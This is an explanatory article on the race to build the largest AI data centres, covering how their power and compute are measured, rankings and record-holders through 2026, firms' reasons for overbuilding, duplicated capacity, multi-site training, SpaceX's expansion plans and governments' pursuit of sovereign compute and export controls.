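# Competition to build the largest AI data centres, and the cost of duplicated computing capacity

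## What the largest AI data centres are and how their size is measured

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, filled mainly with specialised chips for training and running AI models. Since about 2024, a handful of American companies have been opening ever larger ones. Chinese firms and several governments are also building them, mostly separately. The largest sites can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average, and each costs tens of billions of dollars. Rivals that build separately may duplicate capacity that a single builder would have provided once, and people disagree about how much of that duplication is waste. Different sites can be called the "largest" at the same time, depending on how size is measured.

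### What stands on the site, and who owns it

The core of the site is its accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Operators stack them in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, describes a common Nvidia rack that holds 72 accelerators on about half a square metre of floor and uses more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre uses about 10 kilowatts. Operators pack the accelerators closely because chips that share a job constantly exchange data, and short links make that faster.

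Fans and air conditioning cannot carry that much heat out of a cabinet, so coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it outdoors. There, cooling towers release the heat by evaporating water, or air-cooled chillers release it by blowing air over refrigerant coils, which loses far less water. Both are bulky and stand in the open. Electricity comes through a substation from the grid, gas turbines at or near the site, or both, and diesel generators usually supply power during outages.

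Training a model and running the finished model for users, which is called inference, make different demands on a site. A large training run is one job spread over tens of thousands of chips, so it needs a fast network between them, and every extra link can fail. Companies have mostly kept such runs on one site for that reason, though this isn't strictly necessary. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Amazon's Project Rainier cluster spans three states.

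Inference consists of many separate requests, which can run in different buildings and far from the user. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs roughly ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. That delay might matter for a driverless car, but not for someone reading a chatbot's reply. Many sites can handle both training and inference, though some builders plan for only one. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators in Inner Mongolia for inference and did not currently intend to train models on them.

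A site usually involves several parties: the chip maker, the owner of the chips, the tenant who uses them, the power supplier and sometimes a separate developer of the buildings. At New Carlisle in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), Amazon owns the Trainium2 chips, which it designed, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them. At Abilene in Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Direct competitors also rent to each other. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists Anthropic as the user, under an agreement of May 2026 that covers the site's entire capacity. Ownership of a site therefore doesn't reliably show who uses its computing capacity, and the contracts are often secret, so it can be hard to tell who controls that capacity.

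### Power and compute

People measure these sites in two ways, by electricity and by arithmetic.

IT power is the electrical power that the computing hardware can draw, leaving out cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total power of the site divided by its IT power. Take New Carlisle, with an IT power of about 1,037 megawatts (MW), and a PUE of 1.2:

1,037 MW × 1.2 ≈ 1,244 MW

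The extra 207 MW goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment. The 1.2 is the default in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Google that run data centres worldwide at very large scale. The default for other operators is 1.4. Both are peak ratios, which divide a site's total power capacity by the capacity of its computing equipment. The PUE that companies usually publish is an average over a period and tends to be lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09.

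IT power and total power are easily confused. At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer Memphis site, at 1,246 MW, which is almost exactly New Carlisle's *total* power. With a PUE of 1.4, Colossus 2 would need about 1,744 MW in total, so both sites could be described as "1.2 gigawatts" even though Colossus 2 would need about 40% more power. Both figures are maximums, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

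Electrical power is only a rough guide to a site's computing capacity, because chips differ in how much arithmetic they do per watt. The usual unit of computing capacity, or compute, is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. To size a site, Epoch adds up the peak speed of all its accelerators and divides by that figure. New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips have a combined peak speed of 1.62 × 10²¹ operations a second, or about 818,000 H100e. Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic because most frontier training seems to use it. The unit is less suited to inference, which often uses lower-precision numbers. For both training and inference, it measures a peak speed that real workloads rarely reach.

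Few owners publish these figures, so Epoch has to infer most of them. Its staff find the cooling equipment on satellite images, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much IT power that cooling could support. They check the result against building permits and company statements, then estimate compute from the chips the owner was probably installing at the time. The estimate is firmer when the owner discloses its chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) provides an example of the check. In September 2025, satellite images showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. SpaceX later reported about 210 MW of server power for the first cluster in its stock-market filing. Multiplying that by 1.14 to include the rest of the IT equipment gives the 239 MW that Epoch recorded.

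### Which one is the largest

Which AI data centre was the largest at the start of November 2026 depended on how size was measured. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first by current IT power, at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Colossus 2 had the most compute, equivalent to about 1.11 million H100 chips, and New Carlisle came third. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had the most planned IT power and should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

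By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2, which now ranks first on both current measures. The table shows the top five sites in that update, plus Fairwater Wisconsin (as of July) and Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia (as of early November). The last column is calculated by division.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100e) | H100e per MW |
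|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 | 1,184 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 | 789 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 | 1,237 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 | 1,139 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 | 1,209 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 | 446 | 1,209 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81 | 476 |

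The difference between measuring by power and by compute is clearest at Horinger, which has nearly 14% of Colossus 2's power but under 6% of its compute. The compute estimate is lower because Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes the site uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which are less efficient. The ranking of future sites also depends on the unit. Kiplinger, using Epoch's data, ranks the sites of 2030 by compute and puts OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico first, with 5.1 million H100e, and Fairwater Wisconsin third, with 4.5 million.

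### The record since 2024

Epoch AI has also traced which single site held the record for compute at each date. These are the observed records in its edition of June 2026:

| Date | Record-holder | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
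| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

The record changed hands seven times in this period. A line fitted to the observed points grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to simulate its own errors, most fits grew between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, doubling every five to ten months. The record has doubled more slowly when measured by IT power, about every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is expected, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

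The rest of the series consists of projections. In June, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to take the lead at the start of July with 1.1 million H100e, which would be the eighth change of leader. Its later page on the site dates that step to mid-June. Epoch also expected New Carlisle's next stage in June, but now dates it to October. After Colossus 2, it expected no clearly larger site until the second half of 2027, when Google's Goodnight site in Texas should reach 2.0 million. Two sites of about 3.5 million or more, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should follow around the start of 2028.

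The order of the record-holders is much less certain than the steep growth. Epoch expects a record-holder's true compute to lie within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time, and the true date within three months. In five of the seven changes of record-holder, the new leader was ahead by less than a factor of 1.3. For IT power the factor is 1.4, so New Carlisle's 1,037 MW could plausibly be anything from 740 to 1,450 MW, and its lead over Colossus 2 in early November was well within the margin of error.

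New Carlisle is also one of the harder sites to assess. Amazon cools it with outside air, so there are no large chillers to count. Epoch used a rule of thumb to date the opening of the latest two buildings, allowing five months after the roof is complete, plus extra time for unfinished equipment. Revised estimates can change a site's ranking as much as construction does. Prometheus held the record in June's series but was not in the top five by compute on Epoch AI's list on 27 November, when the fifth-place site had 637,000 H100e. Three days later, Prometheus was fourth with 770,000.

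As of early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch looks for the biggest sites first, so the missing compute is mostly at sites below about 100 MW and sites outside the United States. It accepts smaller sites abroad to correct the balance, but most entries are still American, and many places have no public permits to consult. A large foreign site could therefore be missing from the record series.

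### Operating, planned and announced capacity

Most confusion over size comes from mixing three kinds of figure. Operating capacity is the power that the hardware on a site can draw today. Planned capacity is what the site should reach when complete. Epoch includes a future site only once construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. Announced capacity is any figure a company or its backers have made public, whether or not construction has begun.

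Planned capacity can far exceed what is operating. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) lists 369 MW in operation, about a sixth of the 2,263 MW planned. New Carlisle, which is eventually meant to reach 2.2 GW, became "fully operational" in October 2025, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Epoch puts its IT power in that month at 398 MW. The Stratos project in Utah has only been announced. Kiplinger reports that it would have 1.5 GW at first and 9 GW if fully built, and that opposition and lawsuits have delayed its start.

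Sites already under construction also fall behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites would pass one gigawatt of total power between January and July 2026. On Epoch's later figures and default ratios, New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March instead of January, and Colossus 2 around June instead of February. Microsoft's Atlanta site and Meta's Prometheus, due in March and May, were still below one gigawatt at the end of November, even assuming a PUE of 1.4. Some of these differences may come from revised estimates rather than delays.

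The discount is much steeper for proposals in general. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, expects builders to complete half of all proposals above 100 MW, and half of the completed sites to reach their projected power. It concludes that a quarter of the planned power will be used. That is a little too low on its own premises, because the completed sites that fall short would still use some power. If those sites averaged half their projected power, and all the proposals were of similar size, the share would be about 37%.

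## Why firms build before they know the demand

A firm must decide how much capacity to buy long before it knows how many people will pay to use it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the delay at one or two years in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In that time, AI revenue can grow several times faster or slower than the firm expects. Amodei had called this a "real dilemma" two months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). Some of the largest builders have responded by building for the optimistic case, and their chief executives give similar reasons.

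### Why too little looks worse than too much

In July 2024, a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Alphabet, 2024). A year later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate", but that the risk was "higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). He worried that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be possible in three years and that Meta would have built too slowly for it. Goswami (2026) argues more generally in *The AI Investment Cycle* that falling behind threatens a large firm's existence, while overinvesting only costs it money.

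The argument for building early has three premises. A firm that runs short of computing capacity loses customers and research time that it can't win back. It also can't get more capacity quickly. If it has a surplus, it can use it later or rent it out. All three premises are partly true, and some of the best objections come from Amodei, whose company is a large buyer of capacity.

A frontier developer can use the same chips to serve customers or to do research, so a shortage means losing some of one or the other. In a simplified example Amodei gave Patel, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and splits it evenly between inference and training. The inference half supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, the developer moves chips from research to inference. It earns more that year, but risks falling behind with its next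 model and losing the customers it has just gained. Zuckerberg expects the company that is best at each capability to take a large part of the value, which would make falling behind expensive.

But a firm may be able to win back customers it loses during a shortage. In June 2026 Bloomberg's Emily Chang suggested to Amodei that a developer could switch from Claude to a competitor in an afternoon. He replied, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had "never relied" on customers being reluctant to switch, and that the quality of the model mattered most. If so, a firm short of compute loses revenue during the shortage but can win customers back with a better model. Lost research time is harder to make up, though Amodei thinks extra research compute brings diminishing returns. In his example, raising research from 50% to 70% of the compute costs another $20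 billion and gives researchers 1.4 times as much to work with, but makes the model only slightly better. Patel objected that a firm needs the extra compute if its competitor has it, and Amodei conceded "some gain". They disagreed about how much a small lead in quality is worth, and neither gave a figure.

On surplus capacity, Pichai said that Google's infrastructure had "long useful lives" and that the company could use it across its products. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said that Meta could use spare compute to improve its recommendations and advertising, or sell it to the outsiders who were asking for it almost every week. At worst, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would take "some loss and depreciation" while it grew into the capacity. A frontier developer without a large advertising business can still give its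 spare chips to researchers.

The overbuilding that the analyst feared for 2025 hasn't hurt Google's cloud business so far. Its revenue grew 82% in a year, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. It is harder to judge whether Meta's investment will pay off. The company plans $135–145 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, and Meta (2026) reported slightly negative free cash flow for the third quarter.

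Surplus computing capacity is hard to save for later because chips become outdated. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reports industry experts' view that nobody will train a frontier model on the same data centre twice, because by the end of the first run the chips will be out of date and the leading clusters will be larger. Old chips can still run inference, but they must compete with newer, more efficient ones.

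Overinvesting can ruin a developer that depends on outside money, just as falling behind can. Amodei told Patel that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". A one-year delay in revenue would be enough to cause this. Google and Meta can cover a mistake with advertising income, but Anthropic and OpenAI can't. Goswami compares these two with the telecoms operators that borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. Many of those operators went bankrupt, although their cable was useful for decades.

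The last premise, that capacity is slow to arrive, has the most obvious support. New sites need land, permits and power, and buying chips early doesn't shorten the wait for them. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has complained of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". But a firm in a hurry can rent capacity from another that has already built it. Amodei told Chang that the market for compute was "liquid" and that a firm with real demand would get what it needed, though it "might just take a month or two".

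A good rental market complicates the argument for building early, because it helps firms that built too little as well as those that built too much. A builder can't assume that it could easily rent out spare capacity but would find none to rent if it ran short. Renting also helps only when some firms have too many chips while others have too few, so it offers no protection if they all overestimate or all underestimate demand for AI.

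Firms can prepare for high demand more cheaply by buying the parts with long lead times early and the chips late. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, described "staging data center sites" so that the company could add capacity quickly when needed. Servers were the largest part of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in 2024, ahead of data centres. A firm that waits to buy servers can therefore delay much of its spending, but it risks having to queue for chips.

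### A rule for choosing capacity

Operations researchers have a textbook rule for deciding how much to supply before demand is known. They usually explain it with a newspaper seller who has to order tomorrow's papers tonight. Unsold papers are worthless, but ordering too few means losing sales.

Let Cu be the loss on each unit of capacity that a firm needs but doesn't have, and Co the loss on each unit that it has but doesn't need. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is no higher than Q. If the firm has built up to Q, one more unit will stand idle with probability F(Q), and customers will want it with probability 1 − F(Q). The extra unit is worth building as long as

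Cu × (1 − F(Q)) > Co × F(Q)

The two sides are equal when F(Q) = Cu/(Cu + Co), and the firm should stop adding capacity there. If Cu is 3 and Co is 1, the fraction is 3/4, so the firm builds to the 75th percentile of demand. It expects to have idle units about three times in four, and it accepts this because being one unit short costs three times as much as having one unit idle.

The rule gives a less comfortable result when two firms compete for the same customers. Suppose that total demand will be exactly 100 units, and that each firm is equally likely to win 80 or 20 of them. These are the losses for one firm at three levels of capacity:

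| Capacity built | Loss if it wins 80 | Loss if it wins 20 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 × 3 = 180 | 0 | 90 |
| 50 | 30 × 3 = 90 | 30 × 1 = 30 | 60 |
| 80 | 0 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 30 |

Each firm does best by building 80 units, which is also the 75th percentile of the demand it might face. Together they build 160 units for a demand of 100, so 60 stand idle whoever wins. Both firms know total demand exactly but not how it will be split between them, so neither has miscalculated or been too optimistic about AI. A single builder serving all the customers would build 100 units and leave none idle.

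Renting out the spare units after both firms have built doesn't help, because the winner already has all the capacity it needs. If the firms knew before building that they could rent from each other, 50 units each would be enough, because the loser would rent its 30 spare units to the winner.

This result depends, however, on the ratio of Cu to Co. If an idle unit cost more than a missing one, each firm would build only 20 units, and customers who wanted 100 would find only 40. The executives who say that underbuilding is worse don't say how much worse.

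The rule also assumes that every idle unit costs the same, which isn't true for a firm that could go bankrupt. The first few idle units may do little harm, but at some point one more would bankrupt it. A firm with small reserves should therefore stop below the percentile that the rule gives. This may be roughly what Anthropic did. Amodei told Patel that it had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for "the full 10x a year". He also suspected that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet" and were spending huge sums because it sounded impressive. If he's right, those firms chose their capacity less deliberately than the stocking rule implies.

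### Anthropic's shortage in early 2026

A few months later Anthropic ran short of computing capacity. Amodei told the company's developer conference in May 2026 that it had planned for "a world of 10x growth per year" but "saw 80x", VentureBeat reported. Customers ran into usage limits, and he blamed the growth for the company's "difficulties with compute".

The figure of 80 annualises one quarter's growth. Revenue had slightly more than tripled in that quarter, and tripling four times in a row gives 3⁴ = 81. Amodei didn't expect revenue to keep tripling. Tenfold growth a year is about 1.78-fold a quarter, so revenue at the end of the quarter was roughly 1.7 times what the plan implied (3 ÷ 1.78), not eight times. If the need for compute rose in line with revenue, the company needed about 70% more than planned, which is still a lot to find at short notice.

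Amodei denied that he had bought too little capacity "by any reasonable standard". He told Chang that planning for 80-fold growth would have been irrational, because if growth had been only tenfold, the company would have had an eighth of the demand it had paid to serve. In terms of the stocking rule, first-quarter demand was far out in the tail of the distribution. His February remark suggests that the company might have been somewhat short of capacity even at tenfold growth, although he was talking about capacity for a later year.

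Anthropic did find more capacity. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reported that leasing Colossus 1, with its more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, would give it over 300 MW within a month. This was much faster than building a data centre that size, and it was possible because SpaceX, which had acquired the AI company that built the site, had more capacity there than its own users needed. Nobody can observe the sales Anthropic lost in the meantime, but Amodei said in June that growth hadn't slowed. The shortage seems to have done less lasting damage than the case for overbuilding would lead one to expect, though it left the company dependent on a competitor whose owner had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier.

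### Buying ahead of rivals

Besides guarding against its own shortage, a firm may want its rivals to run short. According to Sequoia Capital's essay, a company that was certain AI would transform the world and had no competitors would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performed and put power plants in the right places before committing to several years of spending. Real firms hurry because land, power and labour are scarce, and "if you don't acquire land, power and labor now, someone else will". Smaller firms have even more reason to hurry, since the giants might buy up all the generators and cooling equipment.

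This is Sequoia's reading of the giants' motives. Pichai and Zuckerberg justified their spending by what their own companies might need, and neither spoke of denying anything to others. But if one firm takes the last available grid connection in a county, the next has to wait or go elsewhere, whatever the first one intended.

In economic theory, spare capacity can keep competitors out even if they can buy all the inputs they want. Michael Spence's *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977) describes an established firm that builds more capacity than it normally uses. If a competitor enters, the firm can raise output at once and push the price down until the competitor can't recover its costs. Potential competitors foresee this and stay out, so the spare capacity serves as a deterrent while sitting unused.

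Avinash Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, asked whether the established firm would carry out such a threat. Once a newcomer has arrived, flooding the market hurts both firms, so the established firm might prefer to share it. Money already spent can make the threat believable. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 2 to build and 1 to run. A firm that has already built it will keep selling at any price above 1, but a newcomer needs at least 3. A newcomer that expects a price of 2 after it enters won't build. On Dixit's standard assumptions, the established firm builds more capacity than it would without the threat of entry, but it uses all of it, rather than keeping an idle reserve as in Spence's account.

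Parts of this fit AI. Amodei expects only three or four large developers to last, as in cloud computing, because entry takes so much capital and skill and a newcomer would reduce the profits that attracted it. But in both models an established firm moves first, whereas several large AI companies are building at the same time, and each can reasonably hope that the others will give up. The models also work only if the extra capacity threatens the newcomer with low prices. When customers are already hitting usage limits, new capacity mostly relieves a shortage, and prices may not fall far enough to deter entry.

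The firm making the threat also has to keep control of the capacity. Accelerators are easy to rent out, even to a direct competitor, and a newcomer that can rent doesn't have to build. They also age quickly, so a firm would have to renew its threat every few years at great expense. Rivals also have to know what has been built, which is often hard to tell from outside. For these reasons, securing scarce electrical power before rivals do seems a more plausible motive than the kind of deterrence Spence and Dixit described.

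### One large site or several

Firms put so much capacity in one place mainly to train models. Thousands of chips process different pieces of data at the same time and work out how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. They then combine their results before starting the next step, perhaps a few seconds later. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so groups of chips also divide up the calculations within each step and exchange partial results many times. If one link is slow, the chips that depend on it have to wait.

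The constant exchange of partial results needs the short, fast links inside a rack or building, but combining results once per step can work over slower links between sites. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and two sites exchange two bytes for each. Each site then sends 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, per step, which takes 1.6 seconds over a connection of 10 terabits a second. Distance adds little, since light covers 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds. If a step lasts ten seconds, the delay slows training but is tolerable, and engineers can avoid some of it by sending early results while the chips compute later ones.

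By 2023, Google had already trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, splitting the model within each large group of chips and dividing the data between groups (Gemini Team, *Gemini*, 2023). *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2023) reduced the traffic much further by letting each group train alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results with the others. With eight groups, this matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. But the models had at most 400 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, and the method may lose quality at larger sizes.

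By 2026 the case for a single site had clearly weakened. Amazon's Project Rainier spans three states, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta would work together as one system. Training has also changed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, and much of the compute goes into producing the attempts. Producing them is a form of inference, so other sites can do it and send back the results.

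A single site is still simpler, because it needs no expensive fibre between cities and the operator can switch all of its chips to one job. But a firm that can train models across several sites can add them one at a time and check demand before starting the next. It has less reason to commit to a giant campus years in advance, unless it fears that power will no longer be available if it waits.

### SpaceX's 10 gigawatts

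SpaceX is an extreme example of early building. In late 2026 Elon Musk said he was "highly confident" that the company could add 10 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027 to the roughly 3 GW it already had, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*. The addition would equal eight sites the size of Colossus 2 at the end of November if Musk meant IT power, or about six if he meant total power. In February, Amodei had made a rough mental estimate that the whole industry would build 30–40 GW in 2027, and SpaceX's 10 GW would be a quarter to a third of that.

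Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis think the target is achievable if many things go right, Tom's Hardware reports. They found about 9 GW of potential capacity at the sites they track. If that includes what SpaceX already has, only about 6 GW of the 10 GW of new capacity has a known location.

Power is the hardest condition to meet. SpaceX starts building well before it has settled how to power a site, so it needs a steady supply of gas turbines and permission to run them. Colossus 2 has 89 turbines that can deliver about 2.5 GW, but emissions rules will eventually limit it to about 1.24 GW from its own turbines. An agreement with Mississippi allows the extra turbines only temporarily, and SpaceX has promised to phase them out by July 2027, midway through the target year. The grid should eventually supply another 1.2 GW. That leaves a gap of about 300 MW, which the analysts expect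 SpaceX to cover with batteries, variation in the computing load and possibly more outside power. Batteries can cover peaks, but they can't fill a constant gap because they have to recharge.

The analysts say SpaceX builds quickly because most of its infrastructure and power equipment is effectively in-house, through Tesla, Musk's car and battery company. This may let it avoid the waiting lists that slow other builders. Two fast-growing data centres at Starbase, its rocket site in Texas, suggest that it can repeat what it did in Memphis. Tom's Hardware is more cautious, because Tesla can't supply permits or public consent, and a finished building may still have no working chips.

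Even if SpaceX meets all these conditions, it will need outside tenants for much of the new 10 GW unless its models become far more popular, since its own products didn't fill Colossus 1. At Amodei's rough figure of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, all 10 GW would cost $100–150 billion a year.

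## Why governments compete to host and own AI data centres

Governments also want AI data centres, for reasons that companies' demand forecasts rarely include. Ministers often call the goal "sovereign compute", meaning computing capacity that a state owns or can command under its own law. The term covers three separate aims: access to compute in a crisis, legal control over data and models, and a share of the income from AI. A data centre can serve one of these aims while doing little for the others.

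Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring a country's sovereignty as the share of its compute that comes from sovereign sources. This requires deciding which machines count as sovereign. If an American company fills a building in Abu Dhabi with American chips, it isn't obvious that those chips should count as sovereign compute for the UAE. The British government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 avoids this problem by distinguishing three kinds of capacity: compute that the public sector owns or allocates, private compute inside the country, and compute that Britain can use abroad by agreement.

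### What a site on home soil achieves

In a crisis, access to computing depends on who can switch it off. A domestic site helps if a cable breaks or a foreign supplier decides to serve its own country first, provided the government has the legal power to claim some of the capacity. It helps less if the operator is foreign, because the operator can still suspend the service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. These were office services such as email, but a foreign operator could cut off access to AI accelerators in the same way.

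Relying on foreign chips matters less in a short crisis, because accelerators that are already installed keep working if their maker stops exporting. But the country can't replace those that fail, and the rest will be out of date within a few years, so a domestic operator with foreign chips is protected only temporarily.

Data stored in its home country can still be subject to foreign law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever that data is stored. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. He said he couldn't, but that such a transfer had never happened.

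American law can also restrict how chips are used abroad. A rule that took effect in November 2026 covers accelerators already installed in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the owner starts renting a large amount of their capacity to Chinese companies, it needs a licence from Washington. A government could therefore own every rack in a data centre and still not be free to choose its customers. Hosting a model does not give a government control of it either, since the developer can withdraw or replace it. A government has firmer control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, when it uses machines it runs itself.

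A data centre that uses foreign equipment does less for the host country's income than for its government's other aims. Servers are the largest item in a hyperscaler's infrastructure spending, and a country that imports them sends that money abroad. The profit on the AI service goes to the developer, wherever it pays tax. The host keeps the construction work, the electricity sales, a small number of permanent jobs and any tax it hasn't waived.

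The new American rule shows how owning a data centre differs from hosting one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, but that recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report every month. An American company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, so Malaysia may host more compute if it lets foreigners own it. Malaysia can regulate and tax such a site, and in an emergency it could seize the building, but it would still lack the operator's staff, software and models.

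Estonia, by contrast, owns servers hosted in another country. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it keeps copies of important state databases there, in premises with immunity much like an embassy's. Estonia keeps legal control of the data, which would survive an invasion of Estonia. Luxembourg supplies the electricity and the network connection, so Estonia's access depends on Luxembourg's goodwill, and Luxembourg gets most of the local income. The arrangement covers stored records rather than AI, but AI capacity may also be safer abroad than at home for a small country beside a hostile one.

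### The strategic argument

The United States and China have a further motive. Many officials and analysts in both countries believe that more compute produces more capable AI, that more capable AI makes a state more powerful, and that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead. If all three beliefs are true, a government should want as much compute as it can get and want its rival to have little.

Plenty of evidence shows that more compute makes AI models more capable. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) credits that growth with making advanced chatbots and protein structure prediction possible. But extra compute brings only a modest advantage if a rival can copy the results. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute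 as China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's calculation that this should give American models a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling would add about three months to the lead, and distillation would cancel half of that. China denies that its developers distil American models aggressively.

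It is harder to show that more capable AI makes a state more powerful. Clancy and Naugle treat this link as an assumption that others may reasonably dispute. They compare AI to combat aircraft, where a few planes of the newest generation can beat a larger fleet of old ones. Unlike a new aircraft, however, a model changes what a state can do only after armies, factories and offices adopt it. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing talks less than Washington about a race to human-level AI and more about industrial uses. If use matters more than a lead of a few months, a country with slightly weaker models could gain more from them. It would still need a lot of compute, but for inference rather than for the largest training runs.

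The belief that a lead lasts has the weakest support so far. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) quotes the researcher Lennart Heim, who argues that "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time". That could happen if better models brought in more revenue, which paid for more compute, or if AI did enough of the research to speed up its own development. But chips age, so a country has to keep replacing them to hold a lead in compute, and knowledge of how to build models leaks. Chinese models have been only around six months behind American ones for some time, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. America's large advantage in compute has therefore not yet turned into a growing advantage in models.

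The argument also isn't a reason for a government to own data centres. The US government can get what it wants from private data centres subject to American law, and some of it by denying chips to China. Most other countries can't hope to lead, so they need a different reason to build.

### American permits, land and export controls

The US federal government leaves the construction of data centres to companies and tries to remove obstacles. Executive Order 14318 of July 2025 told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, such as those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to offer suitable federal land. A day later the Department of Energy named four of its own sites for data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. State and local authorities issue many of the important permits for sites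 on private land, so a faster federal process removes only part of the delay there.

The policy also includes export controls. By 2023 Chinese companies could no longer legally buy the best American accelerators, but they could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips. Data centres there sold the chips' computing capacity to China.

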